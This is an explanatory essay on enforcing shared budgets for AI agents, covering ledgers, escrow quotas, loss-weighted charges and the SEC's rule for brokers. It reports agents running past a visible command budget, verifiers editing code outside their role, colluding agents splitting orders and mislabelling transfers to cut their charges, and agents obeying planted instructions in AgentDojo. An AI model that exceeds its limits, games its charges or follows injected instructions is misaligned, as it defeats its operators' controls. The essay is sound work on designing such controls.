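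*HiveMind* (2026) describes a related control for agents that share a limit on requests to a model service. A central program tracks how much of the limit is left and pauses agents before it runs out. An agent that misjudges what the others will do still can't bypass the program, though the program doesn't reserve capacity for any particular agent.

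## A team of agents with twenty test runs between them

In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a team of agents a software task and a shared limit of 20 command runs, which they could use to test their code, for example. Heng tested a program that counts the team's runs and refuses any beyond the limit. In other conditions, the team only saw the count.

If agents can stay within a shared budget when they know the total, they only need a clear display of that total. Otherwise, they need a budget holder that can refuse their requests.

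### Three roles and one count

The task comes from *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that divides a job among three agents and uses the computer's access permissions to keep their roles apart. The planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit files or run anything. The executor edits the files and runs commands but works from a short brief and whatever the planner passes on. The verifier reads the requirements, looks at the executor's evidence and decides whether the work passes.

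Heng used GPT-6 Sol at medium reasoning effort for every agent in every condition, and ran each condition five times on the budgeted task. Heng used two other TeamBench tasks without this budget mainly to check for effects elsewhere.

### Why separate checks cannot protect a shared total

Heng starts with a proposition about agents that each check only their own spending. Suppose two agents share a budget of 10 and have spent nothing. Each wants to spend 6, correctly finds that 6 is less than 10, and goes ahead, so together they spend 12.

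The proof generalises this example. Let B be the budget and sᵢ the amount that agent i has spent. Agent i can test whether sᵢ ≤ B, but the rule that matters is

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≤ B

and no agent's record contains that sum. If two agents each spend B and the rest spend nothing, every separate check passes and the total is 2B. More careful checking of the same records doesn't help. An account that holds all n figures can reject this combination.

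The idea comes from database research. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) show that separate copies of a database can accept changes without coordinating if changes that are valid separately always remain valid when merged. For example, copies can delete users independently without breaking a rule that IDs must be unique, because deleting a user never gives two users the same ID. But they could break a rule that at least one user must remain, because two copies might each delete a different one of the last two users.

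The proposition does not rule out quotas, because separate checks work if the agents' limits add up to no more than B. It also assumes that agents cannot see how many runs the others have used, so it does not support Heng's reading that agents cannot protect a shared budget "however well informed". An agent that sees an exact, current total can stop at 20, though only an experiment can show whether it will.

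Even obedient agents can exceed a shared budget if the count changes after they read it and before they act. If two agents both read 19 and each run one command, the total is 21. That excess is small, but if a shared trigger sets off a hundred agents that have all just read 19, the total reaches 119. A ledger prevents this only if it checks and records each request in a single step before it considers the next.

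### Teams that saw the count still overspent

The table shows the results on the budgeted task. The score gives partial credit, and a full pass means the work met every requirement.

| Condition | Runs that exceeded 20 commands | Commands used | Mean score | Full passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 | 0.860 | 0 of 5 |
| Team shown the live count | 4 of 5 | median 29 | – | 0 of 5 |
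| Ledger that refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | 20 in every run | 0.874 | 2 of 5 |
| Ledger that always keeps 5 in reserve | 0 of 5 | at most 15 | – | – |
| Quotas: 14 for the executor, 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | at most 20 | 0.960 | 4 of 5 |

Showing agents the count reduced the median number of commands from 70 to 29, but only one of the five teams stayed within the budget. Four teams also exceeded the budget with a second version of the live counter, tested later on the same five instances of the task.

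Too few agents were running commands for out-of-date readings to explain an excess of nine, so at least three of the five teams must have carried on well after the count passed 20. The agents under the ledger also kept trying, and the program had to refuse between 1 and 32 further commands in every run.

A single agent that did the whole job never ran more than 20 commands. Heng includes this result only for reference, because working alone changes much more than who counts the commands.

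The ledger with a reserve blocked any command that would leave fewer than five runs, which Heng calls conservative stopping. It kept every team within the budget but left a quarter of the budget unused. The reserve would help if the count lagged, because it could absorb up to five commands not yet recorded, but this ledger was exact, so the reserve had no benefit.

TeamBench compares telling agents about a limit with enforcing it, on a larger scale. Kim and colleagues assigned the three roles either through instructions alone or through access permissions, and analysed 400 runs with older models. The pass rates did not differ significantly, but verifiers tried to edit the executor's code, which was not their job, 256 times under instructions alone and 72 times when permissions enforced the roles.

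Adding an agent to supervise the others may not solve the problem either. Heng's teams already had a planner and a verifier, and they still exceeded their test-run budget. In a separate TeamBench experiment, verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that the automatic grader failed. Those verifiers ran on smaller models than GPT-6 Sol, so a verifier on a newer model might do better, but ordinary code is better suited to counting 20 test runs.

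### A guard that counted the wrong thing

Heng's first attempt at enforcement made no difference. In this earlier set of 27 runs across all three tasks, teams with and without a guard program each achieved one full pass in nine runs. The guard, the task and the grader were all counting different things. The guard monitored an internal tally that the task already kept within bounds. The task's limits ranged from 15 to 30, while the grader always applied a limit of 20.

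An audit after scoring found that teams had issued between 22 and 67 commands. For the next set of runs, Heng fixed the limit at 20 and made the guard and the grader count the same commands.

This mistake would be harder to notice outside a benchmark. A company's agents could do damage through a tool its ledger does not cover, without the ledger ever showing an overdraft. The grader's separate count exposed the problem here, so a budget holder would benefit from occasionally comparing its ledger with an independent record of what the agents did.

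### What five runs can and cannot show

Heng reports p-values for the ledger's advantage, 0.004 against ordinary teams and 0.024 against teams with the live count. But the ledger blocks the 21st command, so a team using it cannot overspend, and no statistical test is needed to show this. The same is true of the quotas.

The experiment was needed to find out whether informed agents would restrain themselves. One failure is enough to show that a visible count doesn't guarantee restraint, but estimating how often teams overspend anyway takes far more than five runs. With four failures in five runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Heng also corrected the count after seeing teams overspend in the first set of runs, so the later runs reproduced a known failure and are weak evidence of how common it is.

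This result may not carry over to every agent that can see a budget, since another model, or a firmer instruction to stop at 20, might do much better. I would still enforce the budget wherever exceeding it mattered, because a change of model or wording could bring the problem back.

The scores matter because people would soon switch off a limit that ruined the work. Teams using the ledger had a mean score of 0.874, compared with 0.860 for teams that used about three times as many commands. Five runs are too few to rule out a modest drop in score, but they show no sign of a large one.

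Teams scored higher under quotas than under a ledger, but this doesn't show that quotas are better, because the teams had different requirements for finishing. Teams under the ledger had to get a pass verdict from the verifier and then pass a repeat of the visible tests. Heng had switched this requirement off for the quota teams, and calls the difference in scores descriptive for that reason. Quotas may also have helped by guaranteeing the verifier six runs, whereas an executor drawing on a common pool can use all 20 before checking begins, and the experiment cannot separate this explanation from the first.

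### The costs of a ledger

A ledger lets any agent use any part of the budget, so none of it goes unused while an agent still needs it. But every agent must be able to reach the ledger before each action. If the connection fails, the agent must either stop working or take actions that the ledger doesn't count.

Database designers face a similar choice. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015) note in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* that coordination between distant data centres can add hundreds of milliseconds to each operation, enough to annoy users. A language model agent often takes several seconds or more per step, so the added delay would matter little. Losing the connection is a more serious problem for agents.

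The ledger also has to store enough detail to check each request. Heng gives the example of a program that records only whether any runs are left. If an agent asks for five runs at once, the program cannot tell whether ten remain, which would be enough, or only one. It can safely approve only one run at a time, whereas a program that stores the exact number can check a request of any size.

A hard stop can do harm even when the count is right. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes users of AI services who hit a usage limit partway through a job and lose what they have already spent on it. An agent that stops halfway through changing a set of files could leave them worse off than if it had never started. This is a reason to reserve enough allowance for a whole job before starting it.

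### Escrow: setting an amount aside

Heng calls the quotas "escrow", after a database method from O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986). O'Neil designed it for transactions that stay open for a long time, such as an order that waits while a customer decides. The usual method locked the whole record until the transaction ended, so nobody else could order the same item. Escrow sets aside only the quantity that the order might need.

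O'Neil works through an example with 100 items in stock.

1. One order sets aside 50. If it goes through, 50 remain, and if the customer cancels, 100 remain.
2. A second order asks for 50 on condition that at least 20 are left. The database refuses, because nothing would be left if both orders went through.
3. The second order then asks for 20 on condition that at least 30 are left. The database accepts, since exactly 30 would remain in the worst case.
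4. When an order is completed, anything it set aside but did not use returns to stock. If it is cancelled, everything returns.

The database approves a request only if it can honour that request however the open orders turn out. It answers immediately instead of making the second order wait for the first, so two orders can't wait for each other indefinitely.

The same procedure would suit the team with 20 runs. The executor could reserve eight for a round of debugging, use five and return three. Meanwhile, the verifier could use the other 12, and the executor could finish its round without being cut off. However, agents may reserve more runs than they need and leave fewer for the others, so reservations need an expiry time or a penalty for holding them.

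O'Neil's method is closer to a ledger with reservations than to Heng's fixed quotas, because one database keeps the whole account. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina (1994) point this out in *The Demarcation Protocol* and trace separate limits at separate sites to other work, which Carvalho and Roucairol formalised in 1982. In both approaches, allowance promised to one user is no longer available to another.

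### The costs of quotas

With quotas of 14 and 6, each agent can work without contacting the other or a central account. The total cannot exceed 20 as long as a program next to each agent enforces that agent's quota. If the agents knew their quotas but nothing enforced them, they would be in much the same position as the teams that saw the count.

The drawback is that one agent can't use the runs another leaves over. Suppose the executor finishes after nine runs and the verifier needs eight. The verifier has to stop at six, although the executor has left five of the team's 20 runs unused.

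A better initial split reduces the waste. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026) that compared two ways of dividing a budget among the stages of a project. In the first, a language model chose the division directly. In the second, the model only estimated how much each stage's quality would improve with more of the budget, and a standard algorithm computed the best division from those estimates.

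The second method kept more of the quality the project would have had with unlimited money. Its advantage grew as the budget shrank from 80% to 30% of the cost of an unlimited run, and was larger for harder projects. The models seemed able to judge which stages needed more of the budget, but worse at turning those judgments into an allocation. For the twenty runs, this suggests having a model estimate how much each further run would help the executor and the verifier, and having ordinary code choose between a 14–6 and a 12–8 split.

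### Lending unused quota safely

No initial split will be right every time, so it helps if agents can lend runs they don't need. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina require the lender's limit to fall before the borrower's limit rises. If the verifier has used two of its six runs and lends three, its limit must drop to three before the borrower's limit rises by three.

| Step | Executor's limit | Verifier's limit | Sum of limits |
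|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loan | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| The verifier's limit falls by 3 | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| The executor's side receives the message, and its limit rises by 3 | 17 | 3 | 20 |

The limits never add up to more than 20, so the team cannot exceed its budget. If the message gets lost, the total stays at 17 and three runs go unused. If the two steps were reversed, the limits would add up to 23 after the first, and a lost message could leave them there. The protocol also rejects any loan that would take the lender's limit below what it has already used, so the verifier could lend at most four runs.

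Balegas and colleagues extend this to many holders without a central authority. In their example, a counter starts at 40 and must not fall below 10, which leaves 30 units to spend. Three copies of the database receive 10 units each and can pass units to one another. A copy works out what it has left as follows:

units left = units created here + units received − units given away − units spent

Only the copy itself can record what it has spent or given away, so those figures are always up to date. Its record of units received from other copies may lag behind. Its recorded balance can therefore be too low but never too high, and a copy that spends no more than that balance cannot break the shared limit. The copies exchange running totals and keep the larger when two versions differ, so a message that arrives twice does not create extra units.

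This guarantee depends on programs that follow the rules exactly. An agent that could edit its own record could increase its own allowance, so it must not have write access to that record. The agent can ask for a loan or offer one, but the programs that enforce the limits should make the transfer.

### Twenty identical units

The budget in Heng's experiment was unusually easy to count. Every command used one run, whether it listed the files in a folder or deleted them, so the team could know its usage in advance. But the budget limited only the number of runs, not their effects on the team's surroundings, so a team could have stayed within 20 runs and still wrecked the project with one of them.

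Side effects rarely come in identical units. To count a deleted file and an unwanted email against the same budget, the budget holder needs to assign a weight to each. Lending between agents also depends on these weights, because a unit of budget that does little harm when one agent uses it may do a lot when another does.

Quotas of 14 and 6 also keep the total within 20 only because the charges can be added together. If each agent were charged only for what its own valve does alone, quotas would not stop the leak through two valves in a row.

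## Fifty purchasing agents charged to one loss account

A ledger that counts commands treats them all alike, but cancelling a draft order costs a company almost nothing, while signing a long-term contract can commit it for years. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Bardia Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler propose a ledger that charges each action for the loss it is likely to leave behind. Theirs is the most developed design for a shared impact budget, though they have tested it only in simulation. (An earlier governance proposal uses the same name for a simple additive cap.)

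Their example is a company with 50 purchasing agents, each handling one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and a second rule limits how often it can order. The company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered losses in a trading day. On most days the agents buy at different times and losses stay well below that limit. Then one supplier price alert reaches all 50, and each sensibly decides to buy immediately. As in Heng's test runs, no agent's record contains the total, so every order passes its own checks.

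### The charge for an order

The charge is an estimate of what the company will have lost after cancelling, returning or otherwise recovering what it can. Nobody knows that loss when the order goes out, so the estimate is deliberately high. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler use the 95th percentile, the amount the loss stays below in 95 cases out of 100. Banks call this kind of figure value-at-risk.

In the simulation, the company recovers an average of 75% of an order's value, but the share varies from order to order. The average loss is therefore 25% of the value, and the 95th percentile is 52%. A $20,000 order loses $5,000 on average and uses up $10,400 of the budget. If the budget is $250,000, a full account works out like this:

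orders admitted = $250,000 / 0.52 ≈ $481,000

expected loss = 0.25 × $481,000 ≈ $120,000

The expected loss is only 48% of the limit because the ledger adds up bad outcomes for every order, and independent orders almost never all go badly on the same day. A full account holds about 30 orders. If they are of similar size, their total loss has a standard deviation of about $13,000, so a loss of $250,000 is extremely unlikely.

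A simpler ledger could charge every order at its full price, but it would allow only $250,000 of orders, about half as much. With a mixture of refundable and final purchases, charging by type let the agents do 1.8 times as much business as the full-price cap and 1.7 times as much as the best cap with a single rate for all purchases. The advantage fell to 1.2 times when the types of purchase were more alike.

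Orders are easy to compare because they can all be measured in money. Harms such as a leaked document or a deleted database may have no sensible common unit. For those cases, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest keeping separate balances for money, lost data, downtime and legal exposure, though they did not test this.

### Three accounts for every order

Each order draws on three nested accounts. One belongs to the agent, one to its workflow (the larger job that it is part of) and one to the owner of the whole fleet. Before an order goes out, the following happens:

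1. A pricing program that the agent cannot alter calculates the charge, c.
2. For each of the three accounts, the ledger checks whether reserved + spent + c is at most that account's budget.
3. If any account fails the check, the ledger refuses the order and leaves all three balances as they were.
4. If all three pass, the ledger adds c to the reserved amount in each and returns a reservation number.

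The ledger completes the checks and the reservation as one operation, so two agents cannot both claim the last of the budget.

The table shows two orders from the same agent, with invented balances. The first is for $30,000, with a charge of $15,600. After the ledger rejects it, the agent tries again with a $20,000 order, which has a charge of $10,400.

| Account | Budget | Reserved and spent so far | With the $30,000 order | With the $20,000 order |
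|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $26,000 | $0 | $15,600 | $10,400 |
| Workflow | $100,000 | $70,000 | $85,600 | $80,400 |
| Owner | $250,000 | $238,000 | $253,600, over budget | $248,400 |
| Result | | | Refused | Accepted |

Fifty equal quotas would give each agent $5,000 in charges, enough for about $9,600 of orders. The median order in the simulation is about $15,000, so most orders would exceed an agent's quota even when the others bought little. Nested accounts avoid this problem because the agents' budgets can add up to far more than $250,000, while the owner's account still caps total charges at that amount. An agent can then place a large order when the others are buying little, but its own limit keeps it from using up the shared budget.

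### Reserving, confirming and cancelling

Reservations follow O'Neil's escrow method, with expected loss in place of items in stock. If the order goes through, the ledger moves the charge from reserved to spent. If the order falls through, the ledger cancels the reservation in all three accounts. A later recovery, such as a successful return, can also bring a refund.

Cycles, a budget-control system for agents, follows almost the same procedure and returns any unused allowance when it records the actual use. A purchasing ledger cannot be settled that quickly, because the company may not know for weeks how much of an order's cost it will recover. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would later compare the charges with settlement records and correct future prices.

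A lost reply can break the procedure. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which two workers may make one payment each.

1. Worker B makes its payment.
2. Worker A reserves its allowance and sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller gives up waiting and refunds A's allowance to the common pool.
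4. Worker B spends the refund on another payment.
5. Worker A's original payment goes through late, making three payments on a budget of two.

Each calculation looked correct when the controller made it, but the controller wrongly treated the lack of a response as proof that nothing had happened. Zhu and Wang keep the charge in place until there is proof that the payment succeeded or that it had no effect. If neither is ever proved, that part of the budget remains permanently unavailable.

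*Pollard* (2026), a control system for agents, is less strict. A worker may crash after making a reservation, so reservations expire and release their allowance to other workers. Its exact guarantee therefore covers only workers that still hold their reservation when they finish.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler list expiring stale reservations as one way to free up budget when it runs low. This is safe for an order that never left the company, but if the order may have reached the supplier, expiry creates the gap that Zhu and Wang describe. The simulation did not test refunds or the full cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling, so it provides no evidence about this problem.

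### Separate limits compared with one account

Each run of the simulation covers one trading day, divided into 1,000 time steps. The agents place about 24 routine orders over the day and about 125 more during a 50-step burst after the price alert. If the day lasts eight hours, the burst takes 24 minutes.

With only the separate limits, the fleet lost more than $250,000 in each of the 300 runs, and its average loss was 2.4 times the limit. With the shared account, the fleet did not overdraw in any of the 300 runs. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the overdraw rate was 1.3%.

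Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then changed the fleet size but kept the same loss limit. The last column is an estimate based on the average loss of 25% per order.

| Agents | Loss under separate limits, relative to the limit | Loss under the shared account, relative to the limit | Share of attempted orders, by value, that fits in the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Below 1 | About 0.48 | Nearly all |
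| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 | 20% |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 | 1% |

The figure of 48 is large mostly because a thousand agents place 20 times as many orders as fifty. A company that ran a thousand purchasing agents would probably also tolerate a larger loss. If it did not, the shared account would protect it by blocking about 99% of what its agents tried to buy.

### Order-splitting and circuit breakers

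An agent can get around a limit on single orders by breaking a large order into small ones. In one test, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million in pieces below the $50,000 limit. The separate limits let all of it through, which raised the fleet's total loss to 3.9 times the limit. The shared account let through $459,000 however finely the agents split the transfer, because it charges by value, and ten orders of $5,000 use as much budget as one order of $50,000.

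The attackers still took about 95% of the account's capacity, leaving very little for honest agents. When each agent was limited to 5% of the budget, the amount the attackers moved fell to $200,000. The total stayed within the limit even with 40 agents colluding.

A circuit breaker lets agents act freely and stops them all once losses reach the limit. With instant information about losses, it stopped them at 1.03 times the limit. When the information arrived 50 steps late, losses reached 2.2 times the limit, nearly as bad as with no shared control.

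The instant circuit breaker allows about $1 million of orders, twice what the ledger allows, and exceeds the loss limit by 3%. A company that could tolerate a small excess might prefer it to the ledger. But nobody learns instantly how much of an order's cost will be recoverable, so a real circuit breaker would be closer to the delayed version.

### Routine orders after a burst

The budget need not equal the loss limit. A larger budget allows more purchases but reduces the margin for error.

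| Budget | Orders a full account admits | Expected loss | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125,000 | $240,000 | $60,000 | 93% of routine orders went through |
| $250,000 | $481,000 | $120,000 | All routine orders before the burst went through, and 14% of the burst |
| $500,000 | $962,000 | $240,000 | Up to 33% of runs overdrew |

Overdrafts began when the budget passed about 1.5 times the loss limit. At twice the limit, the expected loss is almost the whole $250,000, so slightly bad luck is enough to cause an overdraft.

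The main harm comes after the burst of orders has used up the day's budget, because the ledger then rejects every order, including routine ones, until the account refills. A factory could run out of an ordinary part because 50 agents reacted to a price alert that morning. An attacker could also use up the budget deliberately to block orders.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several remedies, including a sub-budget for each workflow so that no single workflow can use the whole budget. When a rogue workflow flooded a common account, an innocent workflow completed 48% of its work without sub-budgets and 89% with a sub-budget of 60% of the total.

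Another remedy is to let an outside authority approve extra orders at a limited pace. With up to 50 approvals a day, 93% of the orders after the burst went through. The approvals added $75,000 of exposure. If the company lost all of it, the typical loss would rise to about $195,000. The ledger records approved orders in a separate account, and the simulation excluded them when checking whether a run had overdrawn. Leaving them out makes sense if somebody has considered the risk, but if the approver accepts everything, the company can exceed its limit without the ledger recording an overdraft.

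How often the budget refills also matters. Over three days at the full daily limit, about $1.44 million of orders can go through, with an expected loss of about $361,000. An attacker who spread a campaign over three periods got 72% of it through. A single budget for all three periods, set at 1.5 times the limit, did not solve the problem because it either halted the fleet or had no effect.

### When the charges are wrong

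The ledger keeps recorded charges within the budget, but real losses can still exceed it if the charges are too low. In every case below, the recorded charges stayed within a $250,000 budget.

| Fault | Runs in which real losses exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Charges half as high as they should be | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers labelled refundable | 77% |
| Price alert also cuts the average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
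| The same, with higher charges starting 5 steps into the burst | 39% |

Halving the charges has the same effect as doubling the budget. Each order uses budget equal to 0.26 of its value instead of 0.52, so the account admits $962,000 of orders instead of $481,000. This is why the 32% here is close to the 33% for the doubled budget. A company could therefore greatly weaken its limit by changing a price table, without changing the budget.

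When charges are too high, the agents can buy too little. At four times the correct charge, they could carry out only 5% of the purchases they proposed. Staff would soon notice and complain, whereas charges that are too low go unnoticed until the losses occur. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that when the correct charge is in doubt, it should be set on the high side.

Agents can deliberately lower their charges by using false labels. A refundable purchase has a small charge because the company can usually get its money back, so the colluding agents labelled final transfers as refundable and moved $1.0 million through the account.

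The proposed defence is to have a trusted registry, rather than the agents, label each action. The registry determines the action's type from the tool's identity, the address it calls and the form of the request. If the type is unclear, the ledger applies the highest charge among the types that fit. This protects the budget from a dishonest agent but not from a mistake in the registry, which would affect every agent that uses the tool.

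The price alert that cuts recovery is the most serious failure because it can happen without anyone lying or making a clerical error. When 50 agents buy the same goods at a high price, the company may struggle to return or resell them. The charges are still based on an average loss of 25%, but the average loss on burst orders is now 75%. If those orders filled the whole account, the expected loss would be 0.75 × $481,000, or about $361,000. Routine orders lower this figure by using part of the budget first, but the expected loss still exceeds the limit if they have used less than about 46% of the budget when the alert arrives.

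### Correlated losses

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler describe this as a failure to account for correlation, but two separate things go wrong in the simulation. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula that helps to separate them. They developed it for the errors of AI traders, but it applies to any average of N quantities with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

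variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. If the losses are independent, ρ is 0 and only that term remains, which is why the total for 30 orders is so predictable. If the losses all rise and fall together, ρ is 1 and adding orders brings no benefit.

Even perfect correlation would explain only 5 of the 59 percentage points. Suppose every order on a given day loses the same share of its value, and that share varies from day to day as the charges assume. A full account then exceeds the limit only when the share is above 52%, which happens on 5% of days by definition. The other 54 points come from the higher average loss during the burst. Orders that share a trigger therefore need a higher charge, which better knowledge of ρ alone would not provide.

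A 95th-percentile charge can also miss rare disasters. Consider a purchase of $10,000 with a 4% chance of losing everything and otherwise no loss. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so the ledger would charge nothing and admit a thousand such purchases, with an expected loss of $400,000. Under expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, the ledger would charge $8,000 for each purchase and stop at 31. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose the percentile measure, value-at-risk, because operators know it and simulating it takes little computation. They acknowledge that it behaves badly when risks are added together and that the ledger could use another measure. For agents that can delete data or leak secrets, I think expected shortfall would be a better starting point.

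### Late detection

The ledger could raise its charges when it detects a shared trigger, but it would have to act very quickly. In each step of the burst, the agents propose about 2.5 orders worth roughly $40,000 in total, which use about $21,000 of the budget. They use $104,000 in five steps. In ten steps they use $208,000, which fills the account when added to the morning's routine orders. In the simulation, a five-step delay, less than three minutes of an eight-hour day, still led to overdrafts in 39% of runs, and a ten-step delay was no better than having no detector.

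Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a more general conclusion from a mathematical model of many agents built on the same underlying AI model. They argue that only measures taken in advance can reduce the risk of an irreversible system-wide event, and that monitoring and later detection cannot. Their proof assumes that reviewers cannot intercept the irreversible action. A ledger that blocks an order before it is sent does intercept it, so the result does not rule out shared budgets. It does apply to a detector that raises the penalty on later orders after the damaging ones have been sent.

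A company that cannot reliably estimate the losses from a burst of orders could go back to charging the loss account the full price of every order. No order in the simulation can lose more than it cost, so $250,000 of orders cannot lose more than $250,000, however little is recovered. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's example, a full-price cap would still admit about half as much as the ledger. They consider such caps too restrictive, but the reduction seems acceptable for a limit that holds through a crisis. The cap would work less well for actions whose possible harm far exceeds their cost, such as a command that deletes a customer's records.

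Other options lie between the two. The company could declare in advance which workflows watch the same signals, then charge each further order from such a group more than the one before. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler leave open how steeply the charge should rise.

### Evidence that agents act together

The simulation assumes that one alert will trigger many agents. To check this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. τ-bench tests agents that use tools to help customers, and AgentDojo tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. About 22% of the agents' tool calls had outside effects, such as paying, refunding, deleting or sending.

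In τ-bench, they treated repeated attempts at the same task as a fleet whose members all met the same situation. They took 165 tasks with at least three attempts each and shuffled the data to see how often the attempts would agree if the task made no difference. The real agreement was far higher, so the task largely determined which outside action an agent took.

In AgentDojo, the agents in each fleet worked on different tasks but encountered the same planted instruction. Thirty-five instructions had at least 20 runs each. On average, 84% of the agents in a fleet took the same outside action, and the lowest share in any fleet was 48%.

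The AgentDojo result is good evidence that one message can influence many agents at once. The τ-bench result is weaker evidence, because agents with the same job are likely to act alike anyway. Neither benchmark records losses, so the traces cannot show whether a trigger also makes losses harder to recover, and the 59% figure depends on that condition. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call the shared-trigger case the common one, but benchmark runs cannot show how often it arises in ordinary business.

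Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a customer service department in which five language-model agents could each compensate the same customer. Each agent had its own approval limit, and company policy capped the total. The agents could look up earlier payments, yet they exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, and all ten models tested did so at least once. Agents under more pressure to perform paid out more and checked the payment history less often. After a change to the workflow's controls, the total stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs, which used one model.

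These agents dealt with the customer one after another, so the cap failed without a burst of activity. Simultaneous orders cause most of the harm in the purchasing simulation, but a shared account would also help with slow, scattered spending.

Buying agents from several companies may not protect a buyer from agents that react alike. Ross and colleagues tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios and found that more capable pairs of models made more similar choices, after allowing for their sensible responses to price. Whether the two came from the same provider made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of models could not reduce the variance below about half that of a single model. With only seven models and one kind of task, the study is more a warning than a settled result, but the same event could clearly still set off agents across a mixed fleet.

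### What a working version would need

The guarantee on declared charges holds only if the ledger can identify which agent is acting, every part of the system uses the same up-to-date account, a repeated message counts only once, and the charges come from a source that the agents cannot influence.

An agent that states its own name can get a new budget by changing it, as Malhotra (2026) points out in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, a talk on running agents inside Anthropic. In the system Malhotra describes, a separate program labels every request, and any job the agent starts inherits the label. This also helps with agents that copy themselves, because the copies draw on the original's budget as long as they run on the same infrastructure.

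The single account is harder to provide across organisations. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft technical standard, requires everyone who can spend from a budget to use one shared store. A deployment that cannot do this may claim only to enforce a separate limit for each program that carries out actions. The draft also keeps the charge for an action whose outcome is unknown, as Zhu and Wang do.

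Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's test, reserving and confirming a charge in all three accounts took a median of 2.6 microseconds. However, the test ran in memory on one machine, and a real ledger would also have to save each charge permanently and coordinate between machines. Their group's earlier system, *Atomix* (2026), addresses a related problem by holding back an agent's actions until they can safely take effect, but it keeps no running total across agents.

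Nobody appears to have published a reply to *The Irreversibility Budget* or an independent implementation of it by early December 2026. Its authors have released the simulator and the benchmark. The closest proposal in finance is *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), which would put a rolling ceiling on actions by customer-facing agents, such as authorising refunds. It would monitor the ceiling across all agents that use the same underlying model, because one update from the supplier could change every agent's behaviour at once.

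Limits already in use are cruder. One of Anthropic's own cleanup agents was meant to delete a few unneeded computing jobs, but a fault in its filter made it select every job. It deleted about 200 of them in 90 seconds, which affected the work of roughly 20 engineers. A neighbouring team then capped deletions at a fixed number per hour for each type of resource and each area of the system. People can override the cap, but not from within an agent's session. Malhotra estimates that a limit of this kind would have stopped the agent after a few tens of deletions. The cap doesn't depend on an estimate of losses, which could be wrong, but it counts a training job with weeks of unsaved work the same as an empty one.

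## Legal limits on the combined exposure of automated traders

Stockbrokers in the United States have had to limit the combined orders of automated traders since 2011. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, adopted the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule applies to every broker that can send orders to an exchange. The broker must set one maximum exposure (the money at risk on trades and open orders) for each customer, however many trading programs the customer runs, and another for its own trading. It must block any order that would exceed either limit.

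Before the SEC issued *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any check. The SEC argued that fast trading programs can build up exposure so quickly that only an automatic check before each order would work.

### One order's path to an exchange

Suppose a customer has a limit of $1 million. Its programs have used $700,000 on completed trades and have another $200,000 of orders waiting at exchanges. One program now tries to buy $150,000 of shares.

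1. The order goes to the broker's system.
2. The system checks that the price and size are plausible, that the order is not a duplicate, and that the customer may trade these shares.
3. It adds the order to the customer's existing exposure: $700,000 + $200,000 + $150,000 = $1,050,000.
4. The total is over $1 million, so the system rejects the order and the exchange never receives it.

The waiting orders count because they might all go through. But some trading strategies cancel most of their orders, so the SEC lets brokers count open orders at less than full value if a model of past trading supports this. If half of this customer's orders usually trade, the total is $700,000 + $100,000 + $75,000 = $875,000, and the new order passes. The broker has to keep checking the model, because on a day when every order trades, the customer will be $50,000 over its limit.

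One firm asked the SEC to count only completed trades and to block further orders once those trades exceeded the limit. The SEC refused because a program could send thousands of orders before the first results came back. Its staff later wrote in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker also may not send an excessive order and then cancel it immediately, because the order might execute before the cancellation arrives.

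A broker can also enforce a total limit without a central ledger. In the SEC's example, a customer with a limit of $1 million trades on five exchanges, and the broker sets a limit of $200,000 at each. These quotas are fixed, so the customer cannot use the unused part of one quota to trade more at another exchange.

### The broker sets the limit and can raise it

The rule leaves the dollar amounts to each broker, which chooses its limits after looking into the customer's business, finances and trading patterns and must be ready to explain its choice. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), the text of the rule, requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker can buy the software from another company if that company is independent of the customer. Only the broker's own staff can change a limit during the day. The SEC thought that a customer who controlled its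 own limit would in effect be policing itself.

The customer's programs cannot exceed the limit, but the broker may raise it after the customer reaches it, as long as the broker follows its procedures and records the reasons. A broker may be tempted to be generous to a good customer, but it bears the immediate financial risk of every order it sends, so a careless increase could cost it money. Its chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

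### Knight Capital's faulty router

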